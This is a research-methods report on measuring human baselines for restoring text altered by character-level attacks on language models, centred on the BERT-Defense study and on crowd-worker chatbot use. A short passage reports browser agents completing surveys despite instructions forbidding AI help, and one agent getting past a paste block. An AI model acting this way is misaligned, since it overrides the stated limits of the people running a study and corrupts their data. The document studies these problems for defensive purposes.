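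These rules cover five of the ten Zéroe attacks: the visual attack, intruders, disemvowelling and the two shuffles. Zéroe's visual attack picks lookalikes by comparing pixels, as the defence does. To avoid defending with the attacker's own method, Keller and colleagues replaced that attack with a version of VIPER that picks characters by their Unicode descriptions. The remaining rules still follow the attacks closely. For example, the lower penalty for vowels applies only to strings without vowels, which are what disemvowelling produces.

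The rules made a large difference to some sentences. One original included "you don't need to have taken classes or earned a degree", and two successive attacks had turned "have taken classes" into "ehva knaet acslses". The attack-agnostic version produced "no, you do ,' nee ,' not besides of never a degree, you are". The attack-specific version got everything right except "don't", which became "do no'", and "earned", which became "have".

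### How the program scored

Keller and colleagues took 400 sentences from STS-B, a standard collection that includes news headlines and picture captions, and altered all of them in 19 ways. These included each Zéroe attack at *p* = 0.3, phonetic attacks at other strengths, and combinations of two attacks. They measured how often sentences were restored exactly, the edit distance from the original, and MoverScore (higher is better), which uses BERT to compare the meanings of two sentences.

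Keller and colleagues published these averages for the single attacks at *p* = 0.3:

| Attack | MoverScore, attack-agnostic | MoverScore, attack-specific | Edit distance, attack-agnostic | Edit distance, attack-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 0.399 | 0.688 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| Inner shuffle | 0.539 | 0.842 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Disemvowelling | 0.574 | 0.794 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Visual | 0.696 | 0.830 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
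| Intruders | 0.845 | 0.861 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Phonetic | 0.569 | 0.587 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Segmentation | 0.820 | 0.808 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Truncation | 0.778 | 0.767 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Natural typos | 0.764 | 0.512 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.832 | 0.562 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The first five rows are the attacks that the rules address. The attack-specific version did better on all five, by a wide margin on the shuffles and disemvowelling. Its MoverScore was much lower on both kinds of typo. Assigning a smaller distance to an edit also brings wrong words closer, which could account for some of the loss. But the edit distances hardly changed, so the size of the drop is puzzling, and Keller and colleagues do not discuss it.

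Even without the rules, BERT-Defense restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences exactly than the spellchecker and the word recogniser under most attacks, though the recogniser matched it on the inner shuffle. Under the heaviest condition, two random attacks at *p* = 0.6, the attack-agnostic version's output was further from the original than the spellchecker's, at 22.3 edits against 20.5. When BERT-Defense gets a sentence wrong, it tends to produce a different sentence, whereas a spellchecker leaves many of the damaged words roughly as they were.

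Keller and colleagues then removed parts of the program to find out which mattered, using sentences altered by two random attacks at *p* = 0.3. They chose this condition as the most challenging, although their own scores were worse at *p* = 0.6. Removing the edit distances lowered the score most. Removing BERT also lowered it considerably, but removing GPT made no real difference. They suggest that such heavy damage often leaves BERT too little context. The program's reliance on edit distances helps explain why the attack-specific rules had such a large effect, since those rules change the edit distances.

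### The human test

For the comparison with people, Keller and colleagues recruited 27 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and ran the test with PsiTurk, a free program for online experiments. Twenty-one were men, and the average age was 38. Twenty were native English speakers and seven were not. Edit distances did not differ significantly between native and non-native speakers (p-value = 0.85), though a group of seven is small for such a test.

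The researchers drew 40 altered sentences from each of nine attack conditions and added 40 unaltered ones. Four different workers restored each of the 400 sentences, giving 1,600 restorations, or 160 per condition. The researchers randomly divided the work into 27 sets of about 60 sentences, none with a repeated sentence. Each worker saw only about six sentences from each condition, mixed in with the others, so they had little chance to get used to any one kind of alteration.

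Each worker read short instructions and saw three examples of altered sentences with their correct restorations. Keller and colleagues call this "3-shot learning", a term researchers normally use for models given a few solved examples. The worker then saw the sentences one at a time and typed a restoration of each.

Workers took 43.9 minutes on average to complete the task, with a standard deviation of 20.1 minutes. This is about 44 seconds per sentence, including time spent on the instructions. BERT-Defense took eight seconds per sentence on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. Workers received $3 plus a bonus of up to $1 based on their score. The bonus averaged $0.56, so average pay was $3.56, or roughly $4.87 an hour. The standard deviation of the bonus was $0.40, which is large for a payment between zero and $1. Many workers must have earned either very little of the bonus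 or nearly all of it, so the human average probably combines some very good scores with some poor ones.

### What the comparison found

The attack-specific version of BERT-Defense matched the workers on all three measures. The attack-agnostic version did slightly worse. Keller and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison.

People and BERT-Defense performed similarly overall but had opposite strengths. People did better on phonetic attacks and struggled with full shuffles. A person can read "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass" aloud and hear most of the original, "Two large dogs running in some grass". BERT-Defense has no information about pronunciation, and its attack-agnostic version wrote "two large dogs rolling in the grass". With a full shuffle such as "ginvdir", a person has to solve an anagram, whereas the attack-specific version only compares its letters with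 those of each dictionary entry.

The result therefore depended on which nine conditions the workers faced. They would have done better relative to the program with more phonetic attacks and worse with more full shuffles. The designers of full shuffle did not expect people to handle it well, and including it lowers the human average, which makes the baseline easier for a program to reach.

The workers' scores also reflect ordinary slips. On the unaltered sentences, which they only had to copy, they made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense.

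Keller and colleagues write in their abstract that an "untrained iterative approach" can perform "on par with human crowd-workers", without mentioning that this applies to the attack-specific version. "Untrained" is accurate in that neither version learned from altered sentences. But a reader could easily think the program had not been prepared for the test, although the researchers had written rules for half the attacks in the benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper they claim more modestly that the attack-agnostic version "may perform competitively even with humans", which fits the results better.

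It is less clear which version is the fair comparison. The workers had no rules for the attacks, which suggests comparing them with the attack-agnostic version. But most adults have read text messages without vowels and know how misspelled words sound, so the workers had some preparation too. Either comparison therefore measures preparation as well as reading skill. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the abstract suggests, which is that a program with hand-written rules for five of the attacks did about as well, on this mixture of conditions, as 27 people with three examples each.

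### A sentence that defeated both

Keller and colleagues illustrate how the different readers fail with the sentence "china gives us regulators access to audit records", in which "us" stands for the United States. After two random attacks at *p* = 0.6 it read "hainc gcive us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo". Keller and colleagues give these restorations:

| Reader | Restoration |
|---|---|
| Crowd worker | hain gives us regulators escape to dubai suborder |
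| BERT-Defense, attack-agnostic | haine gave us regulators space to turn us over |
| Spellchecker | hain give us regulators essay to tufa rsxrdeo |
| Word recogniser | hainc give us regulafors essacf to tufai rsxrdeo |

They observe that people and BERT-Defense tend to fail in a similar way, by writing a grammatical sentence that has little to do with the original, while the other two programs leave heavily altered words unchanged or produce nonsense. The example only partly supports this. The worker replaced "rsxrdeo" with a real word, "suborder", but "escape to dubai suborder" hardly makes sense. Keller and colleagues also do not report how often people failed this way.

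The spelling explains much of the program's failure. "Hainc" has the same letters as "china", but is three ordinary edits away from it and only one from "haine". The attack-agnostic version therefore initially favours "haine" by a factor of about seven. The anagram rule would reduce the distance to "china" to 1, but "chain" would be equally close, so the program would have to use context to choose between them.

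The rule does not help with "tufai", which appears to be "audit" with its letters shuffled and the "d" replaced by its keyboard neighbour "f". That replacement makes the anagram distance 5, higher than the ordinary distance of 4. A reader who guessed that someone had both shuffled and mistyped the word could look for words that share all but one of its letters, in any order. The workers had not been told to expect this combination and the program was not set up for it, so their failure does not prove that the sentence was unrecoverable.

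Later programs can handle some of the alterations that defeated the 2021 readers. GPT-4 recovered fully shuffled sentences almost completely, and Cao and colleagues found that it did about as well with no solved examples as with three, the number the crowd workers had seen. But Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, found that inserting noise after each character still made several newer models much worse at answering questions.

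### Details missing from the paper

The paper leaves out several things that anyone repeating the human test would need. Keller and colleagues present the human scores only as a chart. They refer readers to an appendix for the human evaluation, but the appendix covers the programs alone and lists just their MoverScore and edit distance, so the exact restoration rates appear only in charts. Readers also can't compare the published program scores directly with the human scores, because the program scores are averages over 400 sentences per condition and the workers saw 40.

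The paper also omits the instruction text, the three solved examples and the bonus formula, and its text does not list the nine attack conditions. The front page of Keller and colleagues' code repository explains how to run BERT-Defense but does not mention the human experiment.

Without the instructions, readers can't tell whether the workers knew that letters might be in the wrong order, or what they were supposed to do with a word they couldn't read. The bonus formula matters too. If it rewarded only perfect sentences, a worker stuck on one word had little reason to take care over the rest, whereas a bonus based on edit distance would have paid for every letter recovered.

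## Choosing the readers and the platform

Researchers usually recruit readers for a human baseline on a crowdsourcing platform. Keller and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, but Amazon permanently closed it on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Closure FAQs*, 2026), so nobody can repeat their test there. The choice of replacement affects the baseline because platforms differ widely in how carefully their workers read and how many of them use a chatbot to do the task.

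### How a crowd platform works

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a researcher, or "requester", describes a task, sets the pay and a time limit, and chooses how many workers should do it. She can restrict the task to workers with certain qualifications, such as living in a particular country or having a long record of approved work. Eligible workers can accept the task or ignore it. They can also return it unfinished, and Mechanical Turk told workers that this would not affect their rating.

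When a worker submits the task, the researcher either approves it, which releases the pay, or rejects it. The researcher can add a bonus, and pays the platform a fee on top of what the workers get. Each approval or rejection counts towards the worker's approval rate, which other researchers use as a qualification, so a worker whose task is rejected can lose future jobs as well as the payment. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems workers faced. She relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job before becoming an organiser for the workers' group Turkopticon.

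A high approval rate is weak evidence of careful work, partly because Mechanical Turk automatically approved any work that a requester had not approved or rejected within 30 days. An older comparison of platforms, *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, found that approval ratings did not predict data quality. Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only people with approval rates above 98% to the surveys in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, but still found signs of chatbot use in 83.7% of those who took the standard version on Mechanical Turk.

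### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and at its peak the site reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks (TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*). Amazon gave about a month's notice that it was closing the site, citing only an unspecified "assessment". It also withdrew the same workforce from its data-labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth. Transaction histories stay available until 28 January 2027, so researchers who need payment records from an old baseline should download them before then.

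The closure affects a large share of the field. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 53% had used Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 47% had used Mechanical Turk. Prolific is the obvious replacement, and CloudResearch's Connect is another option.

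Both did better than Mechanical Turk in comparisons made before the closure. In the older study, only Prolific gave high-quality data on every measure without filters. With filters, CloudResearch did well too, but Mechanical Turk remained poor. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave workers on Connect, Prolific and Mechanical Turk 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who reads the questions shouldn't agree with both statements in a pair. Mechanical Turk did worse than the other two platforms on this test.

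Moving to Prolific doesn't remove the need for checks. *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (2025) found high-quality data from only 43% of 345 Prolific participants, against 10% of 354 on Mechanical Turk. Prolific cites this study on its website as evidence in its favour. These comparisons all used questionnaires, so they measure attention and honesty more than reading skill. A restoration test also needs attention and honesty, but no comparable study has ranked the platforms on damaged text.

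### Whose reading to measure

The choice of readers depends on the claim the baseline has to support. Readers who resemble the attacker's audience are suitable if the claim is about what a defence needs to recover. If the claim is about how much of the text anyone could recover, people who proofread, moderate forums or solve word puzzles would give a better estimate than typical readers, whose mistakes through inexperience make the text look less recoverable than it is.

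A researcher who wants the best readers should choose them on one set of sentences and score them on another. Testing an ordinary group once and reporting its best member as the expert rewards luck. For example, if 27 equally good readers each have a 60% chance of restoring any sentence, and each gets 60 sentences, the top score will be about 73% on average.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) compared lay readers with professionals in a related task. They built an attack called ANTHRO from more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online, such as "mor0ns" for "morons", and compared it with TextBugger, an earlier attack that generates alterations by rule. Judges saw an original comment with one version from each attack and chose which version better kept the meaning. In a separate task, they chose which looked more like a person's writing.

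Le and colleagues recruited the lay judges from Mechanical Turk, under stricter conditions than they had found in earlier studies. Workers had to live in North America, hold the site's "master" status, and have completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. They also had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question. The professionals worked for a company and had long experience of labelling toxic comments and hate speech.

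Both groups preferred ANTHRO. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the crowd workers averaged 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for looking human, and the professionals averaged 0.75 and 0.70. Each average comes from about 50 judgements, so chance could easily explain the differences between the groups. Carefully selected crowd workers can therefore stand in for professionals on this kind of question. The result is weaker evidence that they can do so for restoration, because the judges could see the original sentence and never had to work it out.

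Some judges explained their choices by citing what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments, and some searched Reddit to check how often people used a spelling. A human baseline therefore partly measures familiarity with internet spelling. Someone who has never seen "mor0ns" can probably still read it, but reading longer or more inventive disguises depends more on experience. Researchers can gauge this familiarity by asking readers how much time they spend on forums, or by including a few well-known disguises and scoring them separately.

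Screening readers by residence does not reliably select native English speakers, because many residents of North America learned English as a second language. Le and colleagues screened this way, as did Xu and Malkin, who accepted only people in the United States. Native language matters most for phonetic attacks, because readers may pronounce vowels differently from the attacker. The BERT-Defense test had too few non-native speakers to show whether first language makes a difference, so it is safer to ask every reader for their first language and report results for native and non-native speakers separately.

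### Screening tests and attention checks

A screening test raises the baseline even if readers learn nothing from it. Suppose half of the applicants are careful and restore 80% of sentences, and the rest are careless and restore 40%. Without screening, the baseline is 60%. If applicants must first restore at least four of five similar sentences, about 74% of the careful readers pass but only 9% of the careless ones, and the baseline rises to 76%.

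Whether 60% or 76% is the better figure depends on why the careless readers do badly. If they are rushing, their scores are a poor measure of the text's legibility, and the researcher should remove them. If they are trying but find such text hard, they may be typical of the audience, and removing them makes the text look more legible than it is. A screening test can separate these cases, at least roughly, only if its sentences are unaltered, because anyone who can read and type should be able to copy "A man is riding on a boat".

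During the test, researchers can mix unaltered sentences in with the altered ones to catch readers who have stopped paying attention. This is known as a clean-text control. Researchers should not exclude people for poor restorations of altered text, since that removes low scores by definition. They should fix the exclusion rule before seeing any scores, then report how many people it removed and what the baseline would have been with them.

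Web browsers check spelling in text boxes, and phones often correct words as people type. Either could repair a keyboard typo without the reader noticing, so the researcher should turn these aids off where possible and ask readers to use a computer.

### The CAPTCHA study

CAPTCHA puzzles provide some of the best evidence on how test conditions affect human results. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs, with 1,000 workers in the main study and 400 in a follow-up on dropout.

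Each participant solved ten puzzles of the kinds found on popular websites. Most involved pictures, sliders or tick boxes, but three asked people to type distorted characters. The simple version had four characters, the masked version had five with parts covered, and the third had moving characters. These three resemble a restoration task without context, because readers have no surrounding sentence to help them identify the characters.

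The study's summary table lists an accuracy of 50% to 84% for people on distorted text and 99.8% for bots. The bot figure comes from an earlier paper that used different puzzles, so people and bots were not tested on the same images. For the human figures, Searles and colleagues showed each text puzzle to three people and used the rate of agreement among the three answers as a substitute for accuracy.

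Agreement can be higher or lower than accuracy. If two people are each right 71% of the time and never make the same mistake, they agree on only about half the puzzles. If both misread a "5" as an "S", they agree but are both wrong. Capitalization also accounts for much of the disagreement. When Searles and colleagues ignored it, agreement rose from 84% to 93% on the simple puzzles, from 62% to 90% on the moving ones, and from 50% to 73% on the masked ones. In a restoration test, the researcher has the original sentence and can measure accuracy directly.

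Searles and colleagues also tested whether people behave differently when they know what the test is about. Half of the main group signed up for a "CAPTCHA User Study", and the other half for a study of account creation, in which they filled in ten registration forms, each followed by a CAPTCHA. Those filling in forms took 26.7% longer per puzzle on average, and 57.5% longer on one type. They also had more work and were paid differently, so the context may not explain the whole gap.

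The comparison covers speed, not accuracy, but it raises a question for restoration tests. A worker who has agreed to decipher disguised sentences may try harder than someone who comes across one while reading a forum, so a baseline from such workers could overstate how much a real audience would understand.

### What dropout does to a baseline

Searles and colleagues noticed more solved puzzles than the finishers could account for, which meant that some people had left partway through. In the follow-up, they recorded when people left, using both settings and two levels of pay. In each of the four groups, 100 people finished.

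| Setting | Pay | Started | Dropped out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA study | $0.30 | 122 | 22 | 18% |
| CAPTCHA study | $0.60 | 132 | 32 | 24% |
| Account creation | $0.75 | 181 | 81 | 45% |
| Account creation | $1.50 | 139 | 39 | 28% |

These figures count everyone who left after the first puzzle appeared. Of the 174 who dropped out, 66 left at the first puzzle. People in the account-creation setting were about 76% more likely to give up than those in the other setting (38% compared with 21%). Searles and colleagues report 120%, but that figure compares the numbers of people who left (120 and 54). The researchers also ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, which may be why higher pay went with less dropout in one setting and more in the other.

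People left more often at some puzzle types than at others. The slider puzzle, one of ten types, accounted for 46 of the 174 departures, while only nine people left at the simple distorted text. If readers of damaged sentences behave the same way, some will quit when they reach a heavily scrambled sentence, and a baseline that includes only finishers will leave out the people who found the text hardest.

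If weak readers are more likely to leave the study, the human baseline will be too high to represent the audience. Suppose 60 strong readers restore 80% of sentences and 40 weak readers restore 40%, for an average of 64%. If half of the weak readers leave, the average rises to 70%. The baseline can also be too low, because strong readers may leave to earn more elsewhere. If half of them do and all the weak readers stay, the average falls to 57%. A machine could then match the human score only because strong readers had left.

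A researcher who knows how many people left can at least calculate how far off the baseline might be. If 30% drop out and the rest restore 70% of sentences, the average for everyone who started lies between 49% (if those who left would have restored nothing) and 79% (if they would have restored everything). That range is wide enough to change most conclusions about whether a program matches people. Answers that people gave before leaving narrow the range, so the test should save each restoration as the reader submits it.

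How the researcher divides the work can also affect the score. If each sentence is a separate task, workers can return the hard ones, which raises the score without anyone appearing to drop out. Giving each worker a fixed set of sentences prevents this, but the task takes longer, so more people may quit before finishing.

### Workers who let a chatbot answer

Since late 2022, crowd workers have been able to paste a task into ChatGPT and submit its reply. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how many were doing so about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written for an earlier study.

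The widely known estimate of 33% to 46% rests on only 46 summaries by 44 workers. The program classified 21 of them as machine-written at a confidence threshold of 50%, and 15 at a threshold of 98%. With margins of error, the estimate ranges from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records give the method some support, because the program classified as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting. TechRadar's report on the closure mentions only the 46% figure.

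The same research group soon repeated the task on Prolific with more people and found a similar rate (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). Two later studies looked at behaviour instead of writing style. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. Xu and Malkin flagged people who repeatedly copied or pasted text, and anyone who admitted using a chatbot.

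| Study | Data collected | Platform | People | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 44 | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific | 168 | 33–35% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | Prolific | 928 | about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
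| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |

The lower Prolific figures from 2025 don't prove that chatbot use fell. Summarising a medical abstract is hard work that a chatbot can do easily, so people are more tempted to use one for it than for Xu and Malkin's short survey about drones. The 9% was also measured after the researchers had taken steps to deter chatbot use. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

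The Mechanical Turk figure is also questionable, because nearly 41% of the workers there connected from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person. Some of those who admitted using a chatbot may instead have been clicking at random, but a human baseline made of either kind of answer would be worthless. Human baselines collected on Mechanical Turk in its last years therefore deserve more suspicion than older ones. The 27 workers compared with BERT-Defense did their restorations before ChatGPT existed.

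### Why restoration is especially exposed

Readers can easily hand a restoration task to a chatbot, because they only have to copy in a short text and copy out a short answer, and models have been good at the task since at least GPT-4. A correct answer also doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot answers, 64% cited an AI-like writing style as a sign and 32% cited answers that were too similar to each other. Neither sign helps here, because everyone who restores "A man is riding on a boat" correctly writes the same words.

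Chatbot use among workers can raise the human baseline substantially. Suppose that unaided workers restore 30% of fully shuffled sentences and a chatbot restores 95%. If 8% of the workers use the chatbot, the baseline rises only from 30% to 35%. If 83.7% use it, the baseline rises to 84% and mostly measures the chatbot's performance. The keystroke study on Prolific found a similar effect, with flagged participants scoring up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others.

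### Weighing the countermeasures

The easiest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. In their 2023 study, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to combinations of requests and obstacles meant to discourage chatbot use. Asking for a summary "in your own words" made no significant difference. A direct request not to use chatbots lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 24.0%, and to about 16% when the researchers also blocked pasting or showed the text as an image. When Xu and Malkin made a similar request, the rate fell from 8% to zero, but the difference could be due to chance because each group had only 50 people.

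Showing the text as an image stops workers from copying it and, for visual attacks, ensures that every reader sees exactly the same shapes. In 2023, this measure alone lowered estimated chatbot use to 21.5%. It probably helps less now because current chatbots accept screenshots. An image designed to confuse chatbots, such as one with overlapping letters, would also change the task for human readers.

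Blocking workers from pasting text removes one of the best signs of chatbot use. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used a chatbot. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7% of responses, perhaps because those workers had disabled the script that blocked pasting. Another 29.4% of responses were very poor, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin recommend letting people paste and recording when they do.

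Their reasoning is weaker for restoration than for surveys. They argue that few people would retype a chatbot's answer, since retyping takes as long as answering the question. But in a restoration task, typing the answer is easier than working it out. A worker facing "ginvdir" could read "driving" off another screen and type it in a second, which would leave no record of pasting. Their rule also ignores copied or pasted passages of fewer than ten words, so it would miss many of the sentences in a test like Keller and colleagues'.

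Full keystroke records are more promising. Someone solving an anagram is likely to pause mid-sentence and go back to correct earlier guesses, whereas someone copying a finished answer can type steadily. Xu and Malkin suggest studying typing rhythms and backspaces in this way but do not develop a test. A researcher could calibrate one with the clean-text control, which shows how each worker types when there is nothing to decipher.

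Total time is a poor guide to chatbot use. Researchers in the 2026 survey cited unusually fast completion as a warning sign as often as writing style, but Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six (though this difference was not statistically significant). Timing each sentence should be more useful, because a worker who takes the same 15 seconds on a sentence with a light typo as on a fully shuffled one is probably not doing the reading.

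Trick questions help a little in detecting workers who use chatbots. When Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?", 80% of suspected chatbot users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". But workers can answer that question themselves and use a chatbot only for the hard sentences. Asking workers afterwards whether they used a chatbot also catches only some of them. In the 2023 Prolific study, 11 of the 31 workers with clear signs of chatbot use admitted it.

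Workers may also delegate the whole session to a browser agent, a program that reads web pages and fills them in. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three such agents on their surveys. Gemini's refused every time, and Claude's refused whenever the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completed seven of 30 surveys despite that request. Claude's agent got past the block on pasting but produced no keyboard events, and a researcher could spot their absence in the records. These were early products, and a determined user could write better instructions than the test used.

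Researchers also have to decide what to do about the people they flag, since a flag can be mistaken. Of the 44 people in the survey who had seen chatbot answers, 39% rejected the work and 39% blocked workers. Xu and Malkin paid everyone regardless, which avoids punishing honest workers. For a baseline, the researcher should exclude people because of how they typed, never because they scored suspiciously well, since removing high scores would lower the human result and make the machine look better.

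Only supervision deals with workers using a second screen. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort and want platforms to offer locked-down browsers like those students use for exams, but they tested neither. With either measure, a worker could still consult a phone beside the computer. Having someone watch, in person or over video, makes that much harder. Restoration tests are small, which weakens the usual objection that supervision costs too much. Repeating the BERT-Defense test with 27 readers at 44 minutes each would take about 20 hours of supervised sessions.

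Supervised readers are likely to be fewer and less varied than a crowd, and they may try harder because someone is watching. A researcher who wants more variety can give the same sentences to an unsupervised group on Prolific and a smaller supervised group. If the unsupervised group does much better on full shuffles, which are hard for people but not for chatbots, some of its members are probably using a chatbot.

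## Writing the instructions and the worked examples

Even careful readers who do all the work themselves can lose points by misunderstanding the task. For example, the instruction "Restore the sentence" doesn't specify what to do with an unreadable word or a mistake the original writer made. Readers will handle these cases differently unless the instructions cover them.

### What readers need to know

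Suppose someone wants to post "your an idiot" on a forum and disguises it as "y0ur an !d10t". A reader told to recover the original sentence should answer "your an idiot", but a reader told to write correct English should answer "you're an idiot". The answer key contains only the first version, so the second reader would be marked wrong for following the instructions.

Researchers can tell readers to keep the writer's own mistakes, but readers often can't distinguish those from the attack's. Zéroe's natural-typo attack inserts mistakes that real people have made, so a misused "your" could come from the writer or the attack. The simplest solution is to proofread the sentences before altering them, so that correcting every mistake restores the original. But this makes forum posts tidier than real ones, and a researcher who wants realistic posts may prefer to leave the mistakes in and accept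 that readers will make some unavoidable errors.

Instructions also have to say whether readers should guess. One of Keller and colleagues' altered sentences reads "theensuing battls abd airstrikes killed at peast 10 militqnts". Most of it is easy, but "battls" could be "battle" or "battles". A reader who guesses may be right half the time, while one who leaves doubtful words alone can't restore the sentence exactly. If half the sentences in a test contained one such word, and readers restored everything else, they would score 75% if told to guess and 50% if told not to. BERT-Defense builds its output from dictionary entries, so its output always includes a guess for doubtful words, and readers compared with it should guess too. They can tick a box when they are unsure.

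Describing the possible alterations can change a reader's best guess. Every wrong letter in that sentence is next to the right one on the keyboard, including the "s" in "battls", which is next to "e". A reader who expects missing letters would choose "battles", but one who knows to expect keyboard slips has a reason to choose "battle", which is correct.

Keller and colleagues ignored letter case when scoring. Readers who don't know this may waste time deciding which words to capitalise. They mention no allowance for punctuation, which varied among the originals. The caption "A man is riding on a boat." ends in a full stop, but the headline about Chinese audit records does not. A reader who gets every word of the caption right but leaves out the full stop has not restored it exactly.

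Finally, readers need to know which aids they may use and whether speed matters. Researchers can easily overlook speed when they adapt instructions for a model. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) gave models nearly the same instructions that people had received in an earlier experiment. But the people's version ended with "Please answer as quickly as possible", which the researchers replaced with a list of the answer options, so only the people were under time pressure.

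Instructions that cover all these points can still be short:

> Someone has altered most of these sentences. Type each sentence as it was before. If a sentence looks unaltered, copy it. If you can't read a word, type your best guess. Capital letters don't matter, but punctuation does. You may use pen and paper, but not a dictionary, search engine, spellchecker, chatbot or another person's help. Take as long as you like.

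The third sentence matters because readers who expect damage everywhere may "repair" words that were correct.

### How literally people take instructions

Vague or misleading wording can affect people and models differently. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers two short texts with a question between them. Some questions asked whether the second text followed from the first. Others asked something else, such as whether the two texts had the same meaning. For these, the researchers chose texts where the question asked and the question of whether the second text followed from the first had opposite answers, so they could tell which one a worker or model was answering.

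When one question asked whether the texts had the same meaning, all the workers who saw it answered it as written. GPT-4 and the smaller model T0++ answered as though it had asked whether the second text followed from the first, and two other models did so 60% of the time. On misleading questions overall, though, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did. When the researchers replaced the question with an irrelevant remark about Middle English, 79% of the workers still judged whether the second text followed from the first. People seem to fall back on a sensible default when the instructions give them no task, but they follow a clear instruction even if it is the wrong one.

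An instruction to "correct the spelling" could mislead people in a restoration test. In "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass", the words "To" and "sum" are correctly spelled, so a literal reader might leave them alone. A model that ignored the exact wording and restored the sentence would then beat people because the instruction was badly written. If the instructions asked for the original sentence instead, the same reader would look for "Two" and "some".

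### Which examples to show

Worked examples can clear up some of these misunderstandings, but they also tell readers what kinds of damage to expect. In the BERT-Defense experiment, workers saw three solved sentences before working on nine attack conditions. The choice of examples affects which attacks readers are prepared for.

Worked examples help readers more with some attacks than with others. One attack changes "A man is driving a car" to "A wan his driving as car", which consists entirely of real words, so seeing it solved shows readers that a correctly spelled word may still be wrong. "A amn is ginvdir a acr" shows them that the letters in a word may be in any order. An example of truncation helps much less, because most people can see without help that "drivin" has lost a "g".

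The choice of examples can therefore change the human baseline. Suppose that readers restore half the sentences from each of nine attacks without an example, and that seeing an example of an attack raises their score on it to 70% for three of the attacks but makes no difference for the other six. A group shown one example of each of those three attacks would average about 57% across all nine, while a group shown examples of three other attacks would average 50%, even though both groups saw three examples.

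### When readers copy the examples

Readers may also copy features of an example that the researcher never meant to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 datasets of questions written by crowd workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common wording pattern in the examples given to its workers, then counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, about 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected questions contained the pattern. In one dataset about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions, although workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration".

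Such patterns might be the natural way to ask. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. In one task, "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions from people who saw examples and 38% of those from people who did not. In the other, the figures for "What is the name" were 32% and 8%. The test was small and the participants were graduate students in language processing, but the differences are large. The 38% among people who saw no examples suggests that some of the pattern was natural.

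More examples do not necessarily help. In five of the datasets, which had relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the examples. Parmar and colleagues instead suggest giving each worker a different random selection of examples from a large and varied pool.

Readers restoring altered text have less room to copy the worked examples than people writing questions do, because they are trying to recover a particular sentence. The examples are most likely to bias them when the text could be restored in more than one way. If all the examples are picture captions in the singular, readers may lean towards "battle" over "battles". If every example has exactly one altered word, they may stop looking after they find the first. The examples should therefore vary in subject, length and amount of damage, as well as in the kind of attack.

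### Why "3-shot" means different things

A 3-shot test normally gives a model three solved examples and one new problem, then starts over with the same examples for the next problem. The model has the same preparation for the sixtieth problem as for the first. A person who reads three examples and then restores 60 sentences remembers some of the earlier sentences, so "3-shot" describes only the start of the session.

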